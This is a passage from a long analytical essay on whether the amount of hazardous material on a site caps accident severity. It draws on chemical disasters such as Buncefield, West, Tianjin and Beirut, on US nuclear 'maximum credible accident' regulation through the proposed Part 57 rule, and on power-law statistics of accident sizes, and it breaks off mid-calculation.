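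Domino effects can also cross property lines. Three companies operated neighbouring sites at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, all in the top tier under the British regulations that implemented the Seveso Directive. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck at about 03:00 on 11 December 2005 while a pipeline was filling the tank. The tank was full by 05:20, the automatic cut-off apparently failed, and petrol overflowed for another 40 minutes. At the pumping rates the board gives, roughly 300 tonnes spilled. The vapour spread beyond the site and reached a neighbouring company's tanks before it exploded at 06:01. The fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks. Nobody died, in large part because the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning.

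The Buncefield accident shows that a site's inventory isn't always fixed. The petrol that overflowed arrived by pipeline after the tank was full, so if nobody had stopped the pumps, the tank could eventually have spilled more than it could hold. A physical ceiling for the depot would have to include the stock of all three companies and whatever the pipelines could deliver before someone closed them. There is still a ceiling, but calculating it requires deciding how many tanks, sites and pipes could be part of one accident.

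The board could not yet explain why the explosion was so violent, and the legal method is also weak at estimating the strength of a blast. Propane releases about ten times as much energy per pound as TNT, so EPA's assumption that 10% of the fuel takes part in the explosion makes a tonne of propane equivalent to about a tonne of TNT. Cyclohexane has a similar energy content to propane. Turney's figures for the cloud and the blast at Flixborough imply that between 10% and 45% took part. At 45%, the formula would understate the distance the blast reaches by about 40%. Some estimates put the release higher, which would lower the share that took part.

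EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* explains that a smaller quantity can reach further beyond the site boundary than a larger one if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the boundary. EPA's rule then requires the company to file that scenario instead of the one with the largest vessel.

In February 2015, an explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California, came close to causing a toxic release, a hazard that a single-vessel estimate treats separately. According to ISHN's *ExxonMobil California refinery explosion in February a near miss, says CSB*, the explosion threw an 80,000-pound piece of equipment nearly 100 feet. It landed within feet of a tank containing a form of hydrofluoric acid, which can produce a drifting toxic cloud. In ExxonMobil's own worst case, a release of the acid could have injured or killed any of the more than 200,000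 people living within three miles. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, called the explosion a near miss, but ExxonMobil disputed this.

### West Fertilizer's filed worst case

At least one American accident did far more harm than the worst case its owner had filed. West Fertilizer, a small company in West, Texas, reported holding up to 54,000 pounds of ammonia. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the company's emergency planning report said there was no risk of fire or explosion and that the worst possible event was a ten-minute ammonia release that would kill or injure no one. The plant exploded in April 2013. Claims Journal's *Fed Agency Says 80 Dangerous Texas Plants Pose Risk to Public Centers* (2016) reports 15 dead and hundreds injured, and CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports damage to more than 150 off-site buildings.

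The explosion at West came from ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that was not on EPA's list and for which the company had made no worst-case estimate. It is therefore weak evidence against the method of calculating a worst case, and much stronger evidence that a worst case covers only the hazards someone has thought to include. The CSB asked EPA to act on ammonium nitrate, but EPA left it out of its 2017 amendments. In 2023, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023), EPA said it intended to consider adding the chemical to its list.

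Even the ammonia estimate is hard to believe. If one vessel held all 54,000 pounds, EPA's formula gives a distance of 4.2 miles in open country and 2.7 miles in a built-up area. If the stock were split equally between two tanks, the distance would still be about three miles in open country and two in a built-up area. Companies calculate and file these figures themselves, and an implausible one can sit in a government database for years unnoticed. According to Insurance Journal (2013), EPA fined the company only $2,300 in 2006 for failing to update its plan.

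### Grouped vessels and the rule in 2026

In July 2014 the EPA asked for comments on whether companies should add up the contents of small containers stored together. It thought the single-vessel rule gave a reasonable estimate in most cases but had doubts about places such as chemical warehouses. It asked how close together containers would have to be to count as one group, and whether barriers between them could stop a fire from spreading. It also asked whether a worst case should include neighbouring plants connected by a pipeline.

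The single-vessel rule is still in force. According to EPA's page *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*, last updated in April 2026, companies need not consider how releases from several vessels might compound one another. A depot with thousands of cylinders on one lot can base its worst-case estimate on a single cylinder.

In its 2014 request, EPA also raised the idea of limiting severity more directly by requiring companies to review ways to hold less of a hazardous chemical. Until then it had only encouraged them to hold less, partly through the thresholds, since a company that keeps its stock below them avoids the programme. New Jersey had required such reviews since 2008. When the state examined 85 of them, about 48% of the facilities reported that they had adopted or scheduled an inherently safer measure as a result.

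Federal policy has since changed direction several times. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency added requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, and withdrew or changed some in 2019. It restored many in 2024, then announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published in February, proposes revising the 2024 rule, including its provisions on analysing safer technology. EPA extended the comment period to 11 May. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), published in August, describes the proposed changes as substantially deregulatory.

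## Explosions of stored ammonium nitrate and munitions

Explosions of stored munitions or ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, are the cleanest test of premise 1. Nearly all the energy comes from one pile, so anyone who knows what was in it can calculate the most it could have released. A blast also doesn't need wind to reach people, whereas most of a toxic gas released from a tank never reaches anyone's lungs. If the premise is right, no blast should be stronger than its stock allows, and bigger explosions should do harm further away.

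### Six explosions compared

At Halifax, Canada, a ship loaded with munitions collided with another ship. At Texas City, a ship carrying ammonium nitrate caught fire in port. The other four explosions happened on land, at a chemical works in Oppau, Germany, at West Fertilizer in Texas, and at port warehouses in Tianjin, China, and Beirut, Lebanon. TNT equivalent is the amount of TNT that would have made a similar blast. The last column gives a mortality index based on the tonnes that exploded.

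| Explosion | Tonnes present | Tonnes thought to have exploded | TNT equivalent (tonnes) | Deaths | Injured | Deaths per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax, 1917 | – | – | nearly 3,000 | about 1,800 | – | – |
| Oppau, 1921 | 4,500 | 450 | over 500 | 561 | 1,952 | 1.2 |
| Texas City, 1947 | 2,100 | up to 2,100 | 800 to 1,200 | at least 581 | 5,000 | 0.3 |
| West, 2013 | 36 to 54, plus 91 in a railcar | 27 | 5 to 18 | 15 | over 260 | 0.6 |
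| Tianjin, 2015 | 800 | up to 800 | 21 to 250 | 165 to 173 | 720 to 798 | 0.2 |
| Beirut, 2020 | up to 2,750 | about 550 | 120 to 1,120 | 204 to 220 | over 6,500 | 0.4 |

For Texas City and Tianjin, the deaths per tonne assume that the whole stock of nitrate exploded, so the true figures may be higher. The TNT equivalent for Texas City was calculated from the cargo. Estimates for Tianjin differ by a factor of ten. ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, puts the two explosions there at 3 and 21 tonnes of TNT, while BBC News' *Beirut blast was 'historically' powerful* puts the yield at about half of Beirut's, or roughly 250 tonnes. If ARIA's figures are right, less than a tenth of the nitrate exploded, and there were nearly three deaths per tonne of exploded nitrate.

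Even so, the mortality index varies by a factor of about 15 at most across these six explosions, compared with a factor of thousands for the toxic releases at Dakar, Bhopal and elsewhere. Some of this consistency comes from the choice of cases, since these six are famous for killing people. Fires also destroyed ammonium nitrate stores at Bryan and Athens, in Texas, but neither exploded.

### How far the blast reached

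West is the best documented of the six. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) estimates that the explosion had the force of about 11 tonnes of TNT. EPA's cube-root formula gives a reach of about 1,230 feet for a blast of that size. Most of the people injured were within 1,500 feet. The school district had to demolish one school 552 feet away and another 1,263 feet away. A third school, 4,867 feet away, needed little more than new windows and ceilings.

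The Halifax explosion released about 260 times as much energy as the one at West. Blast radius grows with the cube root of energy, so the Halifax blast should have reached about six times as far and covered about 40 times the area. Smithsonian Magazine's *Beirut Blast Was Among History's Largest Accidental Explosions* reports about 1,800 deaths at Halifax, or 120 times the toll at West, and broken windows 50 miles away. The amount of explosive therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the difference between the two tolls.

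The Beirut explosion can be used to check whether inventory limits severity, because researchers measured the blast without relying on the port's records. The port's records listed 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. Published conversion factors equate a tonne of ammonium nitrate to 0.38 to 0.56 tonnes of TNT, so the whole shipment could have produced a blast equivalent to between 1,050 and 1,540 tonnes of TNT.

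Three analyses of the 2020 Beirut explosion all put its yield below the ceiling. Rigby, Lodge and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage*, worked out from 16 social media videos when the blast reached various distances, then compared those times with data from test explosions of known size. Their best estimate was 500 tonnes of TNT, with a reasonable upper limit of 1,120 tonnes. Aouad, Chemissany and colleagues (2020), in *Beirut explosion*, measured how fast the fireball grew in the first 170 milliseconds, using the port's grain silos for scale, and estimated 200 tonnes, give or take 80. A later analysis, reported in Chemistry World's *New analysis puts more accurate figure on size of last year's Beirut* (2021), estimated around 1,000 tonnes.

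Most of the estimates imply that much of the nitrate did not explode. Aouad and colleagues' figure corresponds to 526 tonnes of nitrate, give or take 210. The FBI estimated 552 tonnes, according to L'Orient Today's *FBI probe shows amount of chemicals in Beirut blast was a fraction* (2021). Rigby and colleagues' best estimate would require 900 to 1,300 tonnes, and their upper limit is compatible with the entire shipment. Measurements taken further from the warehouse tend to give higher figures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

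Nobody has established what happened to the rest. A senior Lebanese official suggested that either thieves had taken it or the explosion had blown it out to sea. Naharnet's *Bitar to receive prosecution's review within days* (2026) reported in September that the judge leading the investigation would issue an indictment before the end of the year. The Beirut records may have overstated the amount in the warehouse by a factor of five, whereas the authorized load at Dakar understated the amount in the tank.

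### Similar tonnage, different tolls

Oppau and Beirut are the closest in tonnage exploded, at roughly 450 and 550 tonnes, but Oppau killed more than two and a half times as many people. According to the French Ministry of Environment's *Explosion in a nitrogenous fertiliser plant* (2008), the Oppau silo exploded at 7:32 in the morning, as three trains were bringing workers to a site that employed 8,000. The dead included passengers on those trains. The Beirut warehouse exploded at 6:07 in the evening. *Multicenter assessment of impairments and disabilities associated with Beirut blast injuries* cites studies suggesting that the late hour and the COVID-19 restrictions limited the damage.

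Beirut still had far more injuries than Oppau, about 30 for every death compared with 3.5. This is probably because the blast reached people across a large part of the city, but few were close enough to the warehouse to be killed.

The Oppau and Beirut explosions do not match exactly in tonnage. The French ministry puts the Oppau blast at more than 500 tonnes of TNT because it broke glass 30 kilometres away. That is more than 450 tonnes of a fertilizer that was only about half ammonium nitrate should have produced, so more of the silo's contents may have exploded than the experts thought. If the Oppau blast was equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT and Beirut's to 200, Oppau's covered about 1.8 times the area. That would explain much of the gap in deaths, but Oppau would still have killed more people per unit of area.

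Timing mattered even more at West. The explosion happened at 7:51 on a Wednesday evening, when the schools were empty. During school hours, the two worst-damaged schools could have held 665 students and 86 staff. The same amount of ammonium nitrate could easily have killed many times more than the 15 people who died, so the actual toll was well below the maximum possible. That counts against premise 2, at least for West.

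A fire that precedes an explosion gives people time to leave, but it also attracts onlookers and firefighters. At West, about 20 minutes passed between the first reports of smoke and the explosion. A police officer cleared a park, and a nurse began moving nursing-home residents to the far side of their building. The blast injured 72 of the 130 residents but killed none of them directly. Other people parked at the high school to watch the fire, and volunteer firefighters went towards it. Of the 15 people who died, 12 were emergency responders. At Tianjin, responders were 110 of the 165 dead, according to Xinhua's summary of the official inquiry. The dead at Texas City included all but one member of the fire department.

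The fire in Beirut started about half an hour before the main explosion, according to *Beirut Ammonium Nitrate Explosion*. Fifteen of the 16 people whose videos Rigby and colleagues used were already filming when the warehouse exploded, one of them 85 metres away. Half an hour might have been enough to clear the nearest streets if the authorities had known what was in the warehouse and acted on it.

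The number of people in range can also grow while the stockpile stays the same size, as happened at Bhopal. When West Fertilizer opened in 1962, much of the surrounding town did not yet exist. The town built the intermediate school around 1985 and the high school in 2000. In 2015, 33 of the 40 Texas sites storing more than 10,000 pounds of fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate were within a quarter mile of a home.

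### Beirut with a tenth of the stock

If the port had kept 275 tonnes instead of 2,750, the benefit would have depended on how much of the smaller stock exploded. The FBI's figure implies that about a fifth of the real shipment exploded, and the same fraction of 275 tonnes would be 55 tonnes. But if thieves had already taken most of the real shipment, nearly everything left in the warehouse exploded, and all 275 tonnes might have exploded too.

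The table below starts from the FBI's estimate and uses EPA's blast formula to calculate distances. One end of each range for deaths comes from scaling them in proportion to the area covered, and the other comes from Najjar's cube-root trend for hydrocarbon accidents.

| Tonnes exploding | Reach of the blast (km) | Area compared with 2020 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,750 | 1.7 | 2.9 times | 350 to 640 |
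| 550 (FBI estimate) | 1.0 | the same | 204 to 220 (actual) |
| 275 | 0.8 | 0.63 times | 130 to 175 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 0.22 times | 45 to 100 |

These numbers are rough. Firefighters and port workers beside the warehouse would probably have died in every case, which supports the higher estimates for the small explosions, but homes further out would have escaped the strongest part of the blast, which supports the lower ones.

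Keeping only a tenth of the stock would have saved between about a fifth and four fifths of the lives lost. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much of the nitrate was still there. In either case, the worst possible explosion would have been smaller. The Maritime Executive's *Most of Explosive Cargo Went Missing Before Beirut Blast* (2021) suggests that whoever removed the missing nitrate may have saved the city from a much larger disaster. Customs officials had tried to get the cargo removed legally, asking at least six times for someone to dispose of it, according to National Geographic's *The deadly history of ammonium nitrate*.

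### Separating the piles

A port that has to store 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate can still limit the largest possible explosion by splitting the stock into piles too far apart for one to set off the next. If it were split into ten piles of 275 tonnes, the blast from each would reach a little under half as far as the blast from a single pile of 2,750. Dividing the stock into packages does not have this effect if they are stored together, as in Beirut, where the nitrate was in one-ton bags in one warehouse.

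Some of the ammonium nitrate at West was separated from the rest by luck. A railcar holding 91 tonnes was still waiting to be unloaded. It ended up on its side but did not explode. If it had exploded together with the 27 tonnes in the building, the blast would have covered about 2.7 times the area. The main storage bin was also only partly full, because one of its walls had failed about two years earlier and the company feared another collapse.

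Oppau also had more than one store. The silo that exploded held 4,500 tonnes, and another building on the site could hold 50,000. The French ministry reports that people considered the fertilizer very safe, which is presumably why they kept so much of it in one place. An inspector who shared that belief would have left the fertilizer out of any worst-case estimate, as West Fertilizer did 90 years later.

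Separation may only delay the next explosion. At Texas City, the first ship's explosion started fires and further explosions on other ships and in nearby oil stores, and a second large explosion destroyed another ship, the *Wilson B. Keene*. People have some chance to escape between explosions, but the total toll can exceed what any single explosion could have caused.

Other nearby hazards also need to be separated. The tanks next to the fertilizer building at West held about 15 tonnes of ammonia. A valve leaked after the explosion but the tanks survived, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers a near miss. The Tianjin warehouse held 700 tonnes of sodium cyanide, a poison, according to Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*. A ceiling based only on the ammonium nitrate would not have accounted for the ammonia or the cyanide.

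Separating piles is partly an engineered cap. The empty ground between them cannot jam as a valve can, but it stays empty only while people obey the rule against storing anything there. Swiss Re's *Analysis of Tianjin Port Explosion* summarises the official inquiry, which found that dozens of other hazardous chemicals, a few thousand tonnes in all, made the fire worse and should never have been stored together.

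## The maximum credible accident in nuclear power

When uranium atoms split in a reactor, they leave behind lighter atoms called fission products. Many of these are intensely radioactive, and they make up most of the reactor's hazard inventory. Engineers can calculate how much of each fission product a core contains from the reactor's power and how long it has run, so it should be easier to set a physical limit on accident severity for a reactor than for a chemical works. American regulators began with something close to such a limit, but within ten years they were relying on their judgement of which accidents were credible.

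### The worst possible accident, 1957

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how severe an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the AEC's report on the question, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its report number. WASH-740 assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat in a typical location. In its most severe case, half of all the fission products escaped into the air, and a city of about a million people lay 30 miles away.

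*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the accident as a sudden loss of cooling water combined with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, the strong building around the reactor. It could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The calculation did not depend on any safety equipment working, but the result was not quite a physical ceiling, since half the inventory was not released and most of the city survived.

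Experts consulted by the AEC put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the projected deaths without the probability.

In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, apparently hoping for less severe estimates. Brookhaven's new estimates were worse because reactors had grown and contained more fission products. Reactors have grown much larger since then. Large American reactors now produce 2,600 to 4,400 megawatts of heat, according to NRC (2026), a proposed rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Their output is five to nine times that of the reactor in WASH-740.

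The AEC tried to put the update in context by estimating how likely a major accident was. One contractor used the limited operating data and concluded only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from once in a hundred million years to once in ten million billion years. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC never published the update.

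### TID-14844 and the credible accident

Meanwhile the AEC had to decide how far from towns companies could build reactors, and at first it had no formula for this. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, quote the chairman of its safety advisory committee telling Congress in 1956 that deciding a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC's judgement came under suspicion that year, when it let a group of utilities build an experimental type of reactor in Michigan despite the committee's reservations. Walker and Wellock think the AEC's ambition to promote private nuclear power influenced such decisions.

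In 1962 the AEC published a standard calculation in a report known as TID-14844. It was meant to represent the maximum credible accident, the worst believable one. For a water-cooled reactor, the steps were roughly these:

1. The core melts and releases all of its noble gases (such as xenon), half of its iodine and 1% of its solid fission products into the containment.
2. Half of that iodine sticks to surfaces, so a quarter of the core's iodine remains in the air inside the building.
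3. The building stays intact and leaks 0.1% of its air per day.
4. A person at the edge of the site for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, where iodine collects. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans get about 0.3 a year from natural sources.

The same dose limits applied at a second boundary, further out, over the whole time the cloud took to pass, which the calculation treated as 30 days.

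The first three steps define a source term, meaning the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material released. They combine pessimistic assumptions about the core with the optimistic assumption that the containment building stays intact. A building that leaks 0.1% a day loses about 3% of its air over 30 days, so less than 0.75% of the core's iodine gets out. WASH-740 assumed that 50% would get out, which is at least 65 times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that the containment holds.

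A concrete and steel containment building is more dependable than a pump, and EPA makes a similar allowance for dikes and buildings in its chemical worst cases. But containment is still an engineered limit. The AEC's 1962 siting rules required an assumed accident whose hazards would be "not exceeded by those from any accident considered credible". The hazards from a containment that broke open would easily exceed those of the assumed accident, so the limit was reliable only if the containment could not break open.

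### The China syndrome

That belief lasted about four years. In 1966 the AEC was reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. According to Wellock, experts realised that the molten core of a reactor this large might have enough energy to melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome after someone joked that the molten mass would carry on down to China.

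A larger reactor core had more fission products to release, and the heat from their decay could now also destroy the barrier meant to contain them, so the release fraction was no longer independent of the inventory.

Some members of the advisory committee wanted stronger containments and more varied safety systems. General Electric, which made the Dresden reactor, proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt, and designing the containment on the assumption that the cooling worked. Clifford Beck, an adviser on the AEC's regulatory staff, replied that the company had missed the value of independent defences that differ in kind. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better cooling, but a task force it had set up endorsed making the cooling reliable enough that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC moved its research money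 from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. An industry group argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

The AEC's draft design rules show the change. The 1965 draft required a containment that would survive even if the emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure, and added many more requirements for backup equipment.

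Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said reactor safety had become "probabilistic," not "deterministic." Until then, designers had relied on containment to prevent harm outside the plant in every accident, even the worst. Now they could no longer call the damage in WASH-740 impossible and had to argue that it was extremely unlikely.

### Limited by physics or limited by belief

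An accident may be incredible because it would break a law of physics. For example, a reactor cannot release more caesium than it contains, however badly it is run. Engineers also call an accident incredible when it would require several reliable devices to fail at once. This second limit depends on whether the list of failures is complete and whether the failures are independent.

The AEC soon had a dispute about how often reactor shutdown systems fail. These systems stop the chain reaction quickly when something goes wrong, such as a loss of water to the steam system. In 1969 a consultant, E. P. Epler, estimated that they failed about once in a thousand attempts. Plants needed them about once a year, so at that rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average one such failure a year. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. According to Wellock, the AEC adviser Stephen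 Hanauer called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Epler had allowed for common causes, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect that disables all the backups together. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. If four devices each fail once in a thousand tries and fail independently, all four fail together once in a trillion tries. If their relays come from the same bad batch, the figure may be closer to one in a thousand.

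The dispute led the AEC's staff to write down a goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, with any single type of accident limited to a tenth of that. Nobody could check whether a plant met this goal, because 1,000 reactors would take 10,000 years to accumulate the ten million reactor-years in which one accident of a given type should occur. The AEC nevertheless left the most severe accidents out of its environmental reviews, because it put their probability at about one in a hundred million and therefore considered them not credible.

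In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed dropping the line between credible and incredible accidents. Designers would instead consider a whole range of releases and require larger ones to be rarer. The AEC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 tried to calculate such probabilities for entire plants. Critics found so many faults that the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979, but it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year. Calculating probabilities can evidently help engineers find weak points even when the totals are unreliable. Setting a limit on accident severity requires more than that, because a single overlooked accident could exceed the limit.

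### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 and burned for about ten days. It had no Western-style containment. At Fukushima, in Japan, a tsunami cut off the power for cooling in March 2011, and three cores melted. Their containments leaked but held back most of the contents. The table compares how much of the inventory escaped in each accident, according to the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), with the two early American calculations. Iodine-131 decays within weeks and causes thyroid cancer, while caesium-137 contaminates land for decades.

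| Case | Iodine-131 released | Caesium-137 released |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, worst case | 50% | 50% |
| TID-14844, over 30 days | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | about 50% | about 30% |
| Fukushima, three cores, 2011 | about 2–8% | about 1–3% |

The Fukushima percentages are shares of what the three cores held together.

WASH-740 assumed an iodine release about as large as Chernobyl's, so its worst case was plausible. The maximum credible accident was far milder than either Chernobyl or Fukushima. Chernobyl had no containment, but Fukushima's reactors were an American design and still released at least three to ten times the share of their iodine that TID-14844 allows for.

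The three Fukushima cores contained about two and a half times as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl's but released less than a quarter as much, so ranking the two accidents by inventory alone would have put them in the wrong order.

Fukushima also shows the weakness of considering one reactor at a time. As a share of a single core's inventory, the releases would be roughly three times as large, or up to about a quarter of the iodine. The tsunami disabled equipment at several reactors at once, and explosions and radiation at one hampered work on the others. A physical limit on the site's releases would have to include every core and the spent fuel.

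Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, nearly all of them plant staff and firefighters. WASH-740's worst case had 3,400 early deaths, from a much smaller reactor. At Chernobyl, the heat carried much of the radioactive material high into the air, and the authorities evacuated the nearest town the next day. Forecasts of later cancer deaths range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe. Like the chemical accidents, Chernobyl counts against premise 2, because half the iodine escaped and something other than the inventory kept the early toll low.

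### SOARCA and the accidents it left out

In 2012 the NRC published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), a study of possible accidents at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. SOARCA used detailed computer models of how fuel melts and how fission products settle inside a plant. It found that accidents would release less radioactive material than older studies had assumed and would develop more slowly, which would give people time to leave. The expected number of early deaths was close to zero.

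A 1982 siting study for the NRC calculated 92 early deaths for Peach Bottom and 45 for Surry. The worst release it modelled began within two hours and put about two thirds of the core's caesium into the air.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that the two studies had considered different accidents. SOARCA generally selected accidents with an estimated chance of at least one in a million per reactor-year, or one in ten million if the release bypassed the containment. It left out rarer accidents with a large, early release, the kind the 1982 study had assumed. It also modelled one reactor at a time, although each plant it studied has two.

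The objection is strong if anyone treats SOARCA's result as an upper limit. "Close to zero" applies only to accidents that passed a test of likelihood, and the people who set the test had to rely on estimates much like those Hanauer and General Electric had argued about. The newer models may well describe a given accident better, though, and the old source term may have been too large.

A release a tenth the size does not necessarily do a tenth of the harm. Early radiation deaths require a high dose, so a tenfold reduction can reduce the number of deaths from dozens to none. Later cancers can fall by much less than a factor of ten. In SOARCA, most of the remaining cancer risk came from small doses to people who had gone home after the accident. Suppose a large release would give a town ten times the yearly dose at which the authorities let people return. The authorities would keep the residents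 away until the dose fell to that limit. After a release a tenth the size, the residents could go home at once, but at first they would receive about the same yearly dose as if they had returned later after the large release.

### A ten-tonne limit for small reactors

In May 2026, the NRC proposed a rule, Part 57, that would bring inventory back into reactor licensing. It would offer faster licensing for microreactors, which are small reactors that factories could mass-produce, and for other reactors with similar risks. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, a supportive account, presents the rule as a test of whether regulatory burden can match actual risk.

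A reactor would have to limit the dose to anyone outside the site to 1 rem in an accident, and contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined.

For the dose test, a company could choose between two methods. The "maximum hypothetical accident" assumes a severe release consistent with physical laws, however unlikely. The "maximum credible accident" leaves out assumptions that the company can show to be unrealistic or excessively cautious. The choice between what is physically possible and what is believable, which had caused a lot of trouble in 1966, would be left to the applicant. NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries because their owners chose different methods. Even the hypothetical accident is not the worst that is physically possible, because both methods assume that the plant's barriers leak no faster than the maximum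 rate allowed.

The mass limit differs because no analysis can change how much fuel a core contains. The NRC's reasons for it are that less fuel produces less decay heat, which might remove the need for active cooling, and leaves less material to escape. The large water-cooled reactors it examined contained about 71 to 154 tonnes, and a large molten salt reactor contained about 43. None of the others contained more than 9.3 tonnes, so the limit falls just above the largest of the small designs. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a presentation by NRC staff (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), bases the limit on experience from earlier reactor reviews, not a calculation of harm.

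The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected in June. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they support a mass limit because the dose test depends on many assumptions about weather, fuel and release fractions. But they argue that the NRC has not shown that 10 tonnes is low enough for every design, since the same mass of fuel can carry different risks.

One of their reasons is burnup, the energy produced per tonne of fuel. Their filing gives 45 gigawatt-days per tonne as the NRC's threshold for high burnup in conventional fuel, and 90 to 180 for one gas-cooled design. Caesium-137 accumulates roughly in proportion to burnup, so ten tonnes of fuel at 180 would contain more than half as much caesium as 71 tonnes at 45. Iodine-131 decays so quickly that its quantity depends mainly on the reactor's current power, which the proposal does not limit.

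The mass of heavy metal falls slightly as the hazard grows. A fresh core has the most heavy metal but almost none of the fission products that make an accident dangerous. As the reactor runs, atoms split into these products, and the mass of heavy metal drops from 71 to 69 tonnes in the smallest of the NRC's large cores.

The attorneys general are less convincing when they assume that a larger inventory means a larger release. The gas-cooled design uses fuel particles coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide, which contain the radioactive material. If the layers hold, the release fraction could be very low. That would be a good reason to license the design, but the low release would depend on the coating, not on the ten-tonne limit.

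They also object to the 1 rem test, which the NRC took from its rules for research reactors. They say in the filing that 10 tonnes is 800 to 1,000 times the uranium in a typical university reactor. The licence limits they cite, 12 to 25 kilograms, imply 400 to 830 times. One rem is ten times the yearly limit for a member of the public, and it is the level at which the EPA advises evacuation or shelter. The NRC replies in its proposal that 1 rem is a design yardstick, not an acceptable exposure.

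Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. On 28 October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that the first major change to reactor rules under a presidential order was a different rule, which lets companies use test data from government reactor programmes. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives 23 November as the order's deadline for the NRC's new rules.

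The proposed mass limit applies to each reactor, not to the whole plant, so ten reactors at the limit would contain 100 tonnes, as much as many large cores. In *Part 57*, a critical commentary, Devanney similarly objects that the dose test seems to assume a single isolated reactor, even though trouble in one module could spread to its neighbours. Separate cores make it less likely that the whole inventory escapes at once, unless a flood, fire or shared defect affects them all. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, the proposal would also allow companies to put these reactors inside population centres, so more people could live beside each reactor, though its inventory would be smaller.

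## Whether accident records reveal a maximum size

If premise 2 is right, the accident record should have a cutoff, a size beyond which accidents suddenly become much rarer. Statisticians can estimate a cutoff only when many accidents fall close to it, and very large accidents are rare.

### Power laws with and without an end

Many records of disasters roughly follow a power law. If *L* is the smallest accident in the record, the share of accidents that kill at least *x* people is:

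P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*L* / *x*)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly accidents become rarer as their death tolls rise. Accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common when α is 1 and a fifth as common when α is 0.7, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. The average of any actual record is finite, but it tends to keep rising as the record gets longer and includes larger accidents.

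The formula has to fail somewhere, because the number of people is finite. A truncated power law stops dead at a largest size *H*:

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = [(*L*/*x*)^α − (*L*/*H*)^α] / [1 − (*L*/*H*)^α], for *x* between *L* and *H*

A tapered power law has no largest size, but it falls exponentially near a corner size *C*:

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*L*/*x*)^α × e^(−(*x* − *L*)/*C*)

Accidents at the corner size are about 37% as common as the plain power law predicts. That figure falls to 5% at three times the corner size and to less than 0.005% at ten times. Larger events are very unlikely but still possible, so a corner size is not a maximum, as *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax*, a paper on earthquake sizes, points out.

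Analysts usually draw these curves on a log-log plot, where both scales rise in powers of ten. The horizontal axis shows deaths, and the vertical axis shows the share of accidents at least that deadly. A plain power law is a straight line with a slope of −α. A truncated one follows that line for most of its length, then curves down and drops vertically at *H*. A tapered one bends near *C* and falls more and more steeply, but has no endpoint.

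A truncated curve bends away from the straight line mostly near the cutoff. With an exponent of 0.7, it is about 4% below the line at a hundredth of the cutoff, 20% below at a tenth and 62% below at half. Nearly all the evidence for a cutoff therefore comes from accidents larger than a tenth of it, which are the rarest.

### The same record with two different cutoffs

Suppose that accidents killing at least 10 people follow a truncated power law with an exponent of 0.7. The mean number of deaths is:

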